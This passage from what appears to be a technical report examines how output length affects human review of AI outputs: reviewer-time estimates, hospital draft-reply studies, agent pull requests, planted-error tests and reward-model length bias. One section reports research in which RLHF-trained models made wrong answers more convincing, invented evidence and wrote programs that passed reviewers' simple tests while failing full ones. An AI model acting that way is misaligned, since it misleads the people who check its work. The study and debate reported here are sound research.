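The longer attempts are each less reliable, but their errors are spread across different answers, so the correct answer still gets the most votes on both problems. A user who sees a single attempt may be better off with a moderate length, while a system that takes a vote over many attempts can benefit from longer ones, though they require more computation.

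### Whether the delivered answer grows too

Reasoning training could also lengthen the answer, the only part some people read, because the update treats every token in an attempt alike, including those after the trace. There is little evidence on this, since most studies don't measure the trace and the answer separately. Samineni and colleagues, for example, distinguish the two in their analysis but assume that the answers are about equally long and attribute all differences in length to the trace.

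Nearly all the growth in R1-Zero's output must have been in the reasoning trace, because *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the text after the trace gave only the final result. DeepSeek deliberately made the later model, DeepSeek R1, give users fuller explanations. It had another model rewrite R1-Zero's traces as readable solutions, with an instruction to be "clean and concise", and used these as fine-tuning examples. For general questions, DeepSeek later added a reward model that judged helpfulness only from the text after the trace. It trained this reward model on pairs selected so that chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. The length of R1's answers therefore reflects several choices besides the reward for correct solutions.

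*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) measures the length of both the reasoning traces and the final responses. It compares models trained to reason about written principles before responding with models that are given the principles in a prompt. The trained models wrote 1.7 times as many tokens in total, most of them in the traces. Their final responses were also 101.6% longer on average, mainly because of a Qwen model whose responses were 163.2% longer. Some of the extra length was useful, since the trained models more often explained a refusal and suggested alternatives. But the training used scores from a judge model, so the result is weak evidence about training on checkable answers. The baseline is also a different method, not the same models before training.

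The YapBench scores with reasoning on and off don't settle the question either, because they compare two settings of a finished model and don't measure the effect of training.

None of these studies isolates how training on checkable answers affects the length of the delivered text. This gap matters more for code, because a reward for passing tests doesn't discourage unneeded code. A team can measure the effect by comparing output lengths before and after this training stage, as with preference training, but it should count the reasoning trace, the answer and any changed files separately.

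## Estimating the reviewer's time

A team may know that its model's answers have doubled in length and still not know how much more time its reviewers need. Reading is often the quick part of a review. A sentence that takes five seconds to read can take several minutes to check if the reviewer has to open a log, run a program or ask a colleague. A simple estimate separates the two:

review time = words ÷ reading speed + claims checked × time per check

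Adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute on average, according to psychologist Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading studies. The time per check depends on the job, so the 1.5 minutes used here is an assumption. It is roughly enough time to open a settings file, find the right line and compare it with the claim.

### Applying the estimate to the backup replies

The table below applies the estimate to the four versions of the reply about the nightly backup. For the version with evidence, suppose that the quoted log lines and settings halve the time per check, because the reviewer knows where to look.

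| Reply | Words | Claims | Reading (minutes) | Checking (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 150 | 7 | 0.63 | 10.50 | 11.1 |
| Padded | 450 | 7 | 1.89 | 10.50 | 12.4 |
| With additional claims | 450 | 21 | 1.89 | 31.50 | 33.4 |
| With evidence | 450 | 7 | 1.89 | 5.25 | 7.1 |

The padding adds a little over a minute to the reviewer's time, and the fourteen additional claims add another 21 minutes. At these rates, one extra claim takes as long to check as 357 words of padding take to read. The reply with evidence is three times as long as the original but saves the reviewer four minutes.

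These results depend heavily on the time per check. An administrator who set up the server may be able to confirm each claim from memory in five seconds. A claim that customers received two invoices might take ten minutes to check.

| Time per check | Original | Padded | With additional claims | With evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1.2 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
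| 1.5 minutes | 11.1 minutes | 12.4 minutes | 33.4 minutes | 7.1 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 70.6 minutes | 71.9 minutes | 211.9 minutes | 36.9 minutes |

With five-second checks, padding doubles the review time, and the evidence costs more time than it saves. In this example, evidence is worth reading only if a check without it would take more than about 22 seconds. More generally, reading takes longer than checking when

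words per claim > reading speed × time per check

With five-second checks, the right-hand side is about 20 words. The padded reply has 64 words per claim, so the reviewer spends most of the time reading. With checks of 1.5 minutes, a reply would need more than 357 words per claim for reading to take longer than checking. Reading speed matters less. At 1.5 minutes per check, halving the average reading speed would raise the review time for the padded reply from 12.4 minutes to 14.3.

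The formula leaves out several things. The same two log lines can settle more than one claim in the backup reply, so seven claims may not need seven separate checks. A reviewer who finds a serious error early may reject the reply without checking the rest. Padding also makes claims harder to find.

The estimate's largest omission is that reviewers often don't check everything. Suppose a reviewer allows ten minutes per reply. After reading, the reviewer has time to check six of the seven claims in the original, five of the seven in the padded version, and five of the 21 in the version with additional claims. All three reviews take ten minutes, so a record of review times would show no difference, even though the reviewer approved 16 claims in the last version without checking them.

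### Doctors reviewing drafted replies

Some of the best records of review time come from hospitals. Patients send messages through an online portal, and a model drafts a reply. A doctor reviews the draft and can edit or replace it before sending. The hospital's software logs when the doctor opens the message, starts a reply and sends it.

Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, studied 122 doctors at UC San Diego Health. Of the 52 who volunteered, 25 began receiving drafts at once and 27 three weeks later, in an order set at random. Another 70 doctors in the same departments received no drafts. Across 10,679 replies, the researchers estimated these changes when drafts were available:

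| Measure | Change with drafts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time from selecting the message to starting a reply | +21.8% | +5.2% to +41.0% |
| Time from starting the reply to sending it | −5.9% | −16.6% to +6.2% |
| Length of the reply sent | +17.9% | +10.1% to +26.2% |

Doctors therefore spent longer reading and sent longer replies, while the change in writing time could be due to chance. Median reading time rose by only 5 seconds, from 26 to 31, in the group that received drafts immediately. A 103-word draft that the researchers reproduce would take 26 seconds to read at 238 words a minute. Doctors may have skimmed the drafts, or read them properly only after clicking "Start with Draft", when the software was already counting the time as writing. The analysis also includes replies for which doctors ignored the draft.

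These figures can't show how much more time a longer draft takes to review, because the study compared having drafts with not having them. No doctor received a short draft for one message and a long draft for a similar one. The reading time also includes the patient's message, which doctors had to read anyway. The 17.9% refers to the text that doctors sent, which could be much shorter or longer than the draft they reviewed. The doctor who received the 103-word draft sent 59 words, while another turned a 160-word draft into a 173-word reply.

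The 103-word draft also shows why checking can take longer than reading. It told a patient with elbow pain that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The doctor replaced this with advice to come in for an examination first, since an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an acute injury. That decision took medical judgment, and the draft's length is a poor basis for estimating how much.

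A later study at a Dutch hospital had similar results. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025), Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues analysed 919 replies by 100 clinicians over 16 weeks. The clinicians saw the patient's message and a draft, then chose whether to start from the draft or a blank page. They chose the draft for 58% of replies. The researchers split these replies into two groups by whether the draft and the sent text had at least a 10% word match.

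| How the clinician replied | Median words in draft | Reading (seconds) | Writing (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank page | 49 | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Started from the draft, less than 10% match | 50 | 54 | 100 | 171 |
| Started from the draft, at least 10% match | 53 | 53 | 74 | 153 |

These are medians, so the reading and writing times don't add up to the totals. Clinicians in the group with at least a 10% match wrote faster than those who started from a blank page, but they spent longer reading, and the total times did not differ significantly. They also sent longer replies, with a median of 54 words compared with 34. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages in the three groups may have differed. For example, a clinician who already knew the answer may have read quickly and started from a blank page.

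The researchers also divided the replies with at least a 10% match by length, which gives a rough test of the formula:

| Length group | Median words in draft | Reading (seconds) | Writing (seconds) | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 34 | 56 | 43 | 117 |
| Middle half | 53 | 53 | 74 | 144 |
| Longest quarter | 100 | 55 | 145 | 198 |

Recorded reading time hardly changed, but total time was 81 seconds longer in the group with the longest drafts than in the group with the shortest. The median draft was 66 words longer, which would take about 17 seconds to read. Most of the difference must therefore come from something else, such as checking, editing or thinking about a harder question. The study can't show which, since patients with complicated problems probably received longer drafts.

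Later reviews of this research don't find a reliable time saving either. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies. In one of them, a trial by Garcia and colleagues with 162 clinicians, the time spent reading and writing did not change, but scores for workload and exhaustion from work fell. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of drafted replies. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies and measured time savings were inconsistent, but many clinicians felt less burdened. Starting from a draft may take less effort than writing from scratch, even when it takes as long. A team that wants to know how long reviewing takes should therefore time it, and ask reviewers separately how tiring it was.

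### The size of code changes

Review time is harder to estimate for code, because people don't read code at the speed of ordinary prose and a reviewer often has to look beyond the lines that changed. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) examined 92,042 review comments on changes that coding agents had proposed. Of these, 6.5% referred to something elsewhere in the project, such as an existing function that would suit the task better. The odds of such a comment were 35% higher for every tenfold increase in the number of code files. A fifty-line change may therefore need more checking in a large project than in a small one.

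Most evidence on code written by agents comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge into the code or close. Many studies use AIDev, a public collection of coding agents' pull requests on GitHub. The public records show how many lines changed, who commented and when the change was merged, but not how long anyone spent reading it.

Maintainers tend to merge smaller changes. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that unmerged agent changes had more changed lines and touched more files than merged ones. The unmerged changes also drew slightly more review comments and revisions, but neither significantly predicted merging once other features were taken into account. In *The Dose Makes the Agent*, Destefanis, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) studied how the chance of merging and review friction vary with the size of a change. According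 to Farrag, they found a negative relation for every agent.

The type of task could explain some of this. A large change may add a feature that needs discussion and that the maintainers may not want, while a small one may correct a spelling mistake. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) partly avoids this problem by looking only at performance fixes. The median merged fix changed 90 lines, and the median rejected fix changed 159. Size remained a significant predictor of whether a fix was merged when the researchers accounted for which agent wrote it and who submitted it.

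Size still explained only a small part of whether maintainers accepted a change. A model using size and six other features, including the cause of the problem and the project's popularity, had a pseudo-R² of 0.053. Pseudo-R² roughly measures how well a model explains an outcome, with 0 meaning not at all. It rose to 0.232 after the researchers added several groups of features, including the submitter's standing in the project and the merge rate before the fix arrived. Acceptance seems to depend more on a change's context than on its length.

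Review effort is harder to predict than acceptance. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, gave statistical models only what a maintainer can see when a change arrives, such as its size, its description and the project's popularity. The best models predicted acceptance well, with F1 scores above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but the same information explained only a modest part of the variation in the number of comments and the time until merging. The researchers suggest that reviewers' availability and each team's habits have a large effect. They also point out that a large routine change may need little discussion, while a small one can raise a difficult design question.

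Neither whether a change is merged nor how long merging takes is a good measure of the reviewer's effort. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected changes and found clear failures by the agent in only 35.7% of them. A further 31.2% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. Among 364 merged changes, 79.1% showed no feedback that led to revisions and no corrections by a reviewer. Some reviewers may have read every line of these changes and found nothing to fix, and others may not have read them at all.

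Fast merging can also mean that nobody reviewed the change. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 9.6% of agents' changes and 2.9% of people's were merged within two minutes without a recorded review or comment. A team that measured review by time until merging would count these as its most efficient reviews. Conversely, a change that waits a week for a busy maintainer may take ten minutes to review.

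Mixing different agents in a comparison can reverse the result. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) covers 71,677 pull requests by six agents. It compared changes with and without a co-author and found a gap of −21.8 percentage points across all six agents, but +23.7 points without OpenAI's Codex. A comparison of long and short changes could reverse in the same way if one agent writes most of the short ones and people use that agent for different work.

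The extra lines may also be tests, which can help a reviewer. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that agents' changes with tests were larger and took longer to complete than those without, but maintainers merged both kinds at similar rates. A rule against large changes could therefore discourage agents from adding evidence that the code works.

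Together, these studies make it likely that larger changes meet more resistance, but they don't show how many minutes a hundred extra lines add to a review. Measuring this would require timing reviewers on long and short versions of the same change.

### The cost of model reviewers

Some organizations have models review code because their people can't keep up. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) cites a company where AI tools roughly doubled the number of changes per engineer. Automated reviews came to outnumber human ones, but the load on each remaining human reviewer roughly doubled.

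Model reviewers cost tokens instead of working hours. The researchers had three models review 465 agent-written changes and fix the problems they found. Four agents reviewed each change and a fifth made the fixes, with reviewing accounting for about 85% of the tokens in a typical case. Changes with more lines cost more tokens, and this was the strongest relation in the study. In the statistical model, cost is proportional to the number of changed lines raised to a power:

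| Reviewing model | Power | Extra tokens when changed lines double | Extra tokens when changed lines quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 0.325 | 25% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.445 | 36% | 85% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.595 | 51% | 128% |

Doubling the number of changed lines therefore increases token use by much less than a factor of two, probably because the agents read more than the change itself. They can search the project and open whole files, and even a one-line change requires some of that work. Splitting a large change into several small ones could then use more tokens in total, even if each part is easier for a person to review.

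The study mainly tested CodeHealth, a code-quality score from the company CodeScene, where one of the researchers works. Each extra point on its ten-point scale was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens for changes of the same size. But low-scoring code was usually in much larger files, and when the researchers accounted for file size, the association was no longer distinguishable from zero. A team's bill may therefore depend on the size of the files an agent has to read as well as the size of the change.

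Token cost doesn't measure how good the review was, and the researchers did not check whether the models' comments were correct. If a person has to read those comments before accepting a change, the team should include the time for reading them and checking their claims in its estimate of human time.

### Measuring review time in practice

A team can measure its review time by giving people matched short and long versions of the same work. It should choose tasks from normal use and have someone who knows the subject establish which statements are correct. It can then make the same four versions of each output as in the backup example, keeping the three longer ones about equal in length.

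The team then plants known errors in some outputs, such as a wrong start time or a missing check in a function. A planted error in the short version must also appear in the longer ones, or the reviewers will face different tasks. Errors in the additional claims are useful too, but the team should count them separately. Some outputs should contain no planted errors, so that a reviewer can't do well by rejecting everything.

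Each reviewer should see only one version of a task, because reading one version makes the next easier to review. Random assignment helps keep any version from going mainly to the fastest reviewers or the easiest tasks. Every reviewer should handle some outputs of each kind, with the logs, programs and other tools they normally use, and either approve each output or send it back with the error marked. The software records when they open the output and when they decide. Recording when they open other files also helps show whether they are checking claims or only reading.

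Interruptions can distort these times. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues excluded messages with more than ten minutes of reading or six minutes of writing, and each limit removed about 4% of messages. A similar rule for code might remove the most difficult reviews as well as the interrupted ones. It is better to give reviewers a button that pauses the timer. A team that sets a cut-off should choose it in advance and report the results with and without it.

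With all four versions, the team can estimate its own values for the formula. Suppose that the reviews produce these invented averages:

| Version | Words | Claims | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 150 | 7 | 8 minutes |
| Padded | 450 | 7 | 10 minutes |
| With additional claims | 450 | 21 | 24 minutes |
| With evidence | 450 | 7 | 7 minutes |

The padded version has 300 more words than the short one and takes two minutes longer, so people read at 150 words a minute. The version with additional claims has fourteen more claims than the padded one and takes fourteen minutes longer, or one minute per claim. Replacing the padding with the same length of evidence saves three minutes. The team can use these values to estimate the review time for other outputs of the same kind, but it should measure again for a different kind of work.

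These times are comparable only if reviewers are about equally accurate on all the versions. The team should therefore report the share of planted errors that reviewers caught and the share of correct outputs that they wrongly rejected. If accuracy differs, it can repeat the test with several time limits and compare how long reviewers need to reach the same accuracy. For example:

| Time allowed | Errors caught in short version | Errors caught in long version |
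|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50% | 30% |
| 6 minutes | 80% | 55% |
| 12 minutes | 90% | 80% |

If the team wants to catch 80% of errors, reviewing takes 6 minutes for the short version and 12 for the long one. Without that target, reviewers might have spent 6 minutes on either version, and the team would have concluded that the extra text added no review time.

Planted errors can also show whether reviewers are paying attention. Farrag asked software engineers to check labels that models had given to review comments, and added one or two deliberately wrong labels to every ten items. Farrag planned to discard the work of anyone who caught fewer than 70% of them. On one set of sheets, four readers caught 46 of 52, and on another, one reader caught 14 of 15. However, the wrong labels were on items where all the model judges had agreed, so they were probably easier to spot than a typical mistake.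 A team should base its planted errors on mistakes its own model has made.

Reviewers who find a mistake in every second output will become more suspicious than they are in ordinary work, where mistakes may be rare. Planting errors less often is more realistic but requires more reviews. If the test takes place within normal work, the team also needs a reliable way to remove every planted error before anyone acts on the output.

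The number of reviewers needed depends on the size of the difference the team wants to detect. Tai-Seale and colleagues calculated that they needed 46 doctors to detect a 20% reduction in time when comparing two groups. A test in which the same people review both short and long outputs can usually use fewer reviewers, because differences between fast and slow reviewers largely cancel out. A few very long reviews can still raise the average substantially, so the team should report the median as well.

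## Testing whether reviewers catch fewer errors in longer outputs

Reviewers may miss more errors in a long output without spending more time on it, so a team has to compare their decisions with the correct ones as well as time the reviews.

### Two kinds of wrong decision

A reviewer can accept a wrong output or reject a right one. For a given time limit, the two error rates are:

false acceptance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

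false rejection rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, combines the two and can hide the effect of longer text. In this invented example, every reviewer has three minutes per output. The last two rows each show a way that longer outputs might affect reviewers.

| | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Accuracy if half are wrong | Accuracy if a tenth are wrong |
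|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short outputs | 30% | 20% | 75% | 79% |
| Long outputs make reviewers more trusting | 40% | 10% | 75% | 87% |
| Long outputs make reviewers worse at telling right from wrong | 40% | 30% | 65% | 69% |

In both of the last two rows, reviewers accept a third more wrong outputs than they do when outputs are short. But if only a tenth of outputs are wrong, the more trusting reviewers have the highest accuracy, because they reject fewer correct outputs. A team that tracked only accuracy would think that longer outputs had improved its reviews.

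### Longer explanations and confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether longer explanations make people trust an answer more. Their paper, *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models*, was later retitled *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants saw each question with the model's answer and an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. About 60 people took part in each of the three experiments that varied length.

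The researchers prompted the models for responses of three lengths. For a long explanation, they asked the model to explain its answer. For a short one, they also told it to use as few words as possible. The third length gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." GPT-3.5's long explanations averaged 770 characters and its short ones 227, while PaLM 2's averaged 441 and 123. Each length had three versions, in which the model said it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure".

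Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, though the paper shows the size of this increase only in a plot. The longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of certainty. If these participants had accepted every answer they rated above a fixed level, longer explanations would probably have led them to accept more right answers and more wrong ones.

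An early version of the study, with about 40 participants per experiment, compared only long and short explanations and had weaker results. For GPT-3.5, it found no clear effect of length on participants' confidence. For PaLM 2, longer explanations raised confidence only when the explanations expressed uncertainty. Some of the effect in the final version may therefore come from having an explanation at all, rather than from its length.

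The longer explanations also contained more claims. In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked which of four chemical compounds had an incorrect name and wrongly chose iron(III) nitrate. Its short "somewhat sure" explanation had one sentence about the compound's name. The long one added a false statement about the charge of the nitrite ion and worked out a formula from it. A chemist might have noticed the mistake, but most participants had no specialist knowledge. In the early experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, only 32% of their choices were right. The study therefore measured how people judge text they can't check, not how a reviewer judges text with the server log open.

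Stating the right level of certainty helped participants more than a longer explanation did. GPT-3.5 was right on about 55% of the questions, but participants who read its ordinary explanations put the chance that it was right at 77% on average. When the explanation was worded to show that the model was not sure, the average fell to 52%. The researchers then kept only the ratings for which the stated certainty matched the model's own probability for its answer. This raised the AUC from 0.59 with ordinary explanations to 0.69 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and from 0.60 to 0.65 for PaLM 2. They chose the cut-offs for "sure" and "not sure" using the same ratings, so these gains are probably somewhat too high. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, GPT-3.5's AUC was 0.65.

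### Reading and listening

Longer explanations might be more useful if they contained real evidence instead of a model's own arguments. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a system that finds answers in Wikipedia. The system gave an answer, its confidence as a percentage, and either the sentence containing the answer or the whole passage around it, about 100 tokens long. Some participants read this on a screen, and others heard it read by a synthetic voice.

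Seventy-five people tested each version. Each person judged 40 answers, half of them wrong, and was not allowed to look anything up. Accepting a right answer earned 15 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 15 cents, and rejecting an answer had no effect on pay.

| | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Median time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence on screen | 74.7% | 32% | 10.4 seconds |
| Passage on screen | 77.6% | 30% | 16.1 seconds |
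| Spoken sentence | 75.6% | 34% | 24.3 seconds |
| Spoken passage | 70.4% | not stated | 44.9 seconds |

Listeners were significantly less accurate with the passage than with the sentence. Readers were slightly more accurate with the passage, but this difference could easily be due to chance. They also took 55% longer with the passage, so the experiment doesn't show that a longer explanation would help someone with a fixed amount of time. Because half the answers were wrong, we can estimate that readers rejected about 15% of right answers with the passage and 19% with the sentence. Most of their small gain came from accepting right answers rather than catching wrong ones.

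The spoken and written passages had the same content, but readers were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than listeners. Listeners have to take in the words in order and can't skip or go back to a sentence as readers can. Nearly 65% of listeners said the passage was too long, while more than 85% of readers said its length was right. Extra text seems to do more harm when people can't easily find the part they need.

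Packing more information into the same number of words did not help either. The researchers wrote one-sentence summaries that were as long as the evidence sentence but included more facts from the passage. Listeners were 71.3% accurate with these summaries, compared with 75.6% for the sentence from Wikipedia. A shorter output may therefore be no easier to check if the model has compressed the same information into fewer words.

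People often accepted wrong answers that the evidence didn't support. For example, the system answered that baseball's National League had 30 teams and quoted a sentence that said 30 teams play in the National League and the American League, with 15 in each. Many participants accepted 30 even though the correct answer was in the quotation. Including evidence in an output helps only if the reviewer compares it with the claim.

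### Why people skip checks

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. When checking takes too much effort for too little gain, they accept the answer. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

chance of an error × loss from missing it > cost of checking

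To test this, the researchers asked people to find the correct exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. In some versions it also showed the path it had taken, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The researchers measured overreliance, their term for the false acceptance rate.

In one experiment, some participants saw the path drawn on the maze, while others saw the same path written beside it as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". There were 170 people in each group. On mazes of medium and high difficulty, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the drawn path. The written directions were no better than no explanation. To check them, people had to trace each step through the maze themselves.

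Making the error more obvious had an even stronger effect. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, the 15 participants who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions. This is a very small group, and few real mistakes are as easy to mark. Marking a model's false claims would require identifying them first, and they could then be removed instead.

A drawn path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no difference in the smallest, which people could easily solve themselves. To reduce overreliance, an explanation therefore needs to save the reviewer work compared with doing the task from scratch.

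In another experiment, 114 people could earn either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. If one suggestion in four is wrong, catching every error adds an average of 12.5 cents per maze at the higher rate but only a quarter of a cent at the lower one, which is too little for most people to bother tracing a path through a large maze.

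These experiments varied how hard an explanation was to use, not how long a text was for the same content. They still suggest how padding and additional claims could lead to missed errors, since both make a full review more work. Evidence can reduce that work if it is easy to match to the claim. In the backup reply, two log lines beside the statement about the two starts are like the path drawn on the maze, while attaching the whole log at the end would be more like giving the reviewer written directions.

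### More missed errors in the same review time

People can miss many more errors without spending less time reviewing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared outputs from small models before and after reinforcement learning with rewards based on human judgments. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge an answer and argument about a long passage, and they could consult the passage. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests.

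The researchers used two reward models for the question task, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because the students also relied mostly on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after training | All decisions that were wrong, before → after training |
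|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The false acceptance rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their wrong outputs more convincing. On the question task, people used the full three minutes whether the outputs came from before or after training. On programs, their average time rose only from 540 to 558 seconds, while the false acceptance rate rose by more than half.

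Wen and colleagues give several reasons for the increase, but their main analysis does not measure output length, so the study can't show whether length contributed. On the question task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. Their wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Because these programs were hard to follow, the students relied more on running tests, which the programs often passed. One wrong program passed every test the students wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The students' reliance on tests fits the idea that people turn to an easier check when a thorough one takes too much effort.

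The cause of the models' behaviour is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that bugs in the training setup may explain much of it. During training on the question task, the model received only the first 482 tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000, and the reward model received none of the passage. The model often lacked the information to answer correctly, so it could earn a higher reward only by sounding more convincing.

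Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the training with a newer model, and gave the full passage to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy then rose along with the reward. The original researchers reply that many training systems cut off long texts, and that a reward model without the passage imitates a person who has no time to check it. The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary preference training makes models misleading. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with people, so the evidence still stands that people accepted more of these particular wrong outputs without spending less time on them.

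### How well the evidence supports claims about length

There is moderate evidence that longer text can make people more confident in it. Steyvers and colleagues report their own results and cite a randomized trial by Goldberg and colleagues, in which people found longer peer reviews more persuasive and informative even though they contained the same information. Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that people preferred the shorter of two answers may not conflict with this, because their participants saw both versions and could notice that the longer one added little. A reviewer normally sees only one version, and may also trust a long answer without liking it.

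The claim that length makes people worse at catching errors has less support. In the experiment by González and colleagues, longer explanations made listeners less accurate, but readers did no worse. Steyvers and colleagues found that long explanations did not improve people's judgment, which is weaker than showing harm. Wen and colleagues found that people missed more errors within a fixed time, but they were not testing length.

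None of these experiments tested how well people find errors in padded and unpadded versions of the same output under the same time limit. The planted-error test described for measuring review time would do this. To separate the effects of length and layout, a team could add a version that keeps the same words but moves the evidence away from the claims it supports.

The evidence that people catch more errors when an explanation is easy to check is stronger than the evidence that they catch fewer in longer outputs. Vasconcelos and colleagues changed only how they presented a path, which changed how many wrong suggestions people accepted. No experiment here varied both ease of checking and length, so it is still uncertain whether ease of checking matters more. For now, a team has better reason to put evidence next to each claim and state uncertainty accurately than to set a word limit.

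Most of these studies used models that are now several years old, and the participants often saw wrong answers. If errors fall from one output in five to one in fifty, each check is a tenth as likely to find one, so the expected benefit of checking also falls by a factor of ten unless each missed error does more harm. Reviewers may then check less, even if outputs don't get longer.

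## Choosing a method of length control

The best way to shorten a model's outputs depends on why they are long and on what the company can change. A company that trains its own model can repair the reward model used in preference training, or add a length term to the reward used in reasoning training. A company that buys access to a finished model can only change the model's instructions and settings.

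### Training a reward model on pairs that separate length from content

In ordinary preference data, longer answers often contain more information, so a reward model can't easily learn whether raters cared about the content or the length. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) adds pairs of answers that differ only in content or only in length. An automated process writes two sets of variants of each answer. One set keeps the meaning but changes the length, for example by adding filler or cutting repeated sentences. The other keeps about the same length but changes the content, for example by removing a detail. A classifier then checks whether a variant has kept the original meaning.

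The variants first show which of the reward model's preferences depend on length:

flip ratio = comparisons in which the preference reverses ÷ all comparisons with a length-changed variant

Suppose the reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. If the preference reverses in 7 of 10 comparisons with variants whose length has been changed, the flip ratio is 0.7. Kim and colleagues treat a ratio above 0.5 as length bias. They then add a training pair in which A, cut to the length of B, loses to B. They also add a pair in which A beats a variant of the same length with worse content, which trains the reward model to judge content as well.

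Kim and colleagues report less length bias in the reward model and more concise outputs from models trained with it. The method's weakness is that the new label comes from the reward model's comparison of the answers at equal length, not from a person. If the shortened version of A has lost the log line that made it the better reply, and the classifier misses this, the reward model is trained on a wrong label. The method suits a team whose reward model fails the padding test and who can have people check a sample of the rewritten answers.

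Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, don't need rewritten answers. An ordinary reward model learns from two answers to one prompt. Theirs also learns from one answer under two prompts, which differ only in a length requirement. The Bradley–Terry formula then compares the prompts:

P(prompt 1 preferred to prompt 2) = exp(reward under prompt 1) ÷ (exp(reward under prompt 1) + exp(reward under prompt 2))

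Suppose raters chose a 150-word answer to "Why did the backup run twice?" If the prompt also asks for fewer than 50 words, the same answer fits it less well, so the answer should get a higher reward with the original prompt. The requirement added for the rejected answer is one it meets, so that answer should get a higher reward with the requirement included. Each comparison uses the same answer with two prompts, so the reward model has to compare the answer's length with the request and can't rely on length alone.

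Cai and colleagues found that ordinary training also quickly teaches models to follow length instructions, but often lowers the quality of their answers. When they applied their formula to DPO, the resulting model had higher quality ratings than those trained with the other methods they compared, and it wrote shorter answers. This method is the most natural choice for a product whose users ask for a particular length and don't get it.

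### Removing length from the score

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, show why this is crude. They plotted reward against length for reward models trained on people's choices between chatbot answers. Reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. These invented numbers show what a fixed penalty does to a curve of that shape:

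| Answer length | Reward due to length | Penalty at 0.004 per token | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| 100 tokens | 1.0 | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| 400 tokens | 1.0 | 1.6 | −0.6 |

The penalty leaves much of the bias among short answers and creates the opposite bias against long ones.

Their method, FiMi-RM, learns the curve instead. After ordinary training of the reward model, a small network that sees only an answer's length tries to predict the reward. The network and the reward model then take turns to train, eight steps at a time, with opposite aims:

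network: maximize |correlation between reward and predicted reward|

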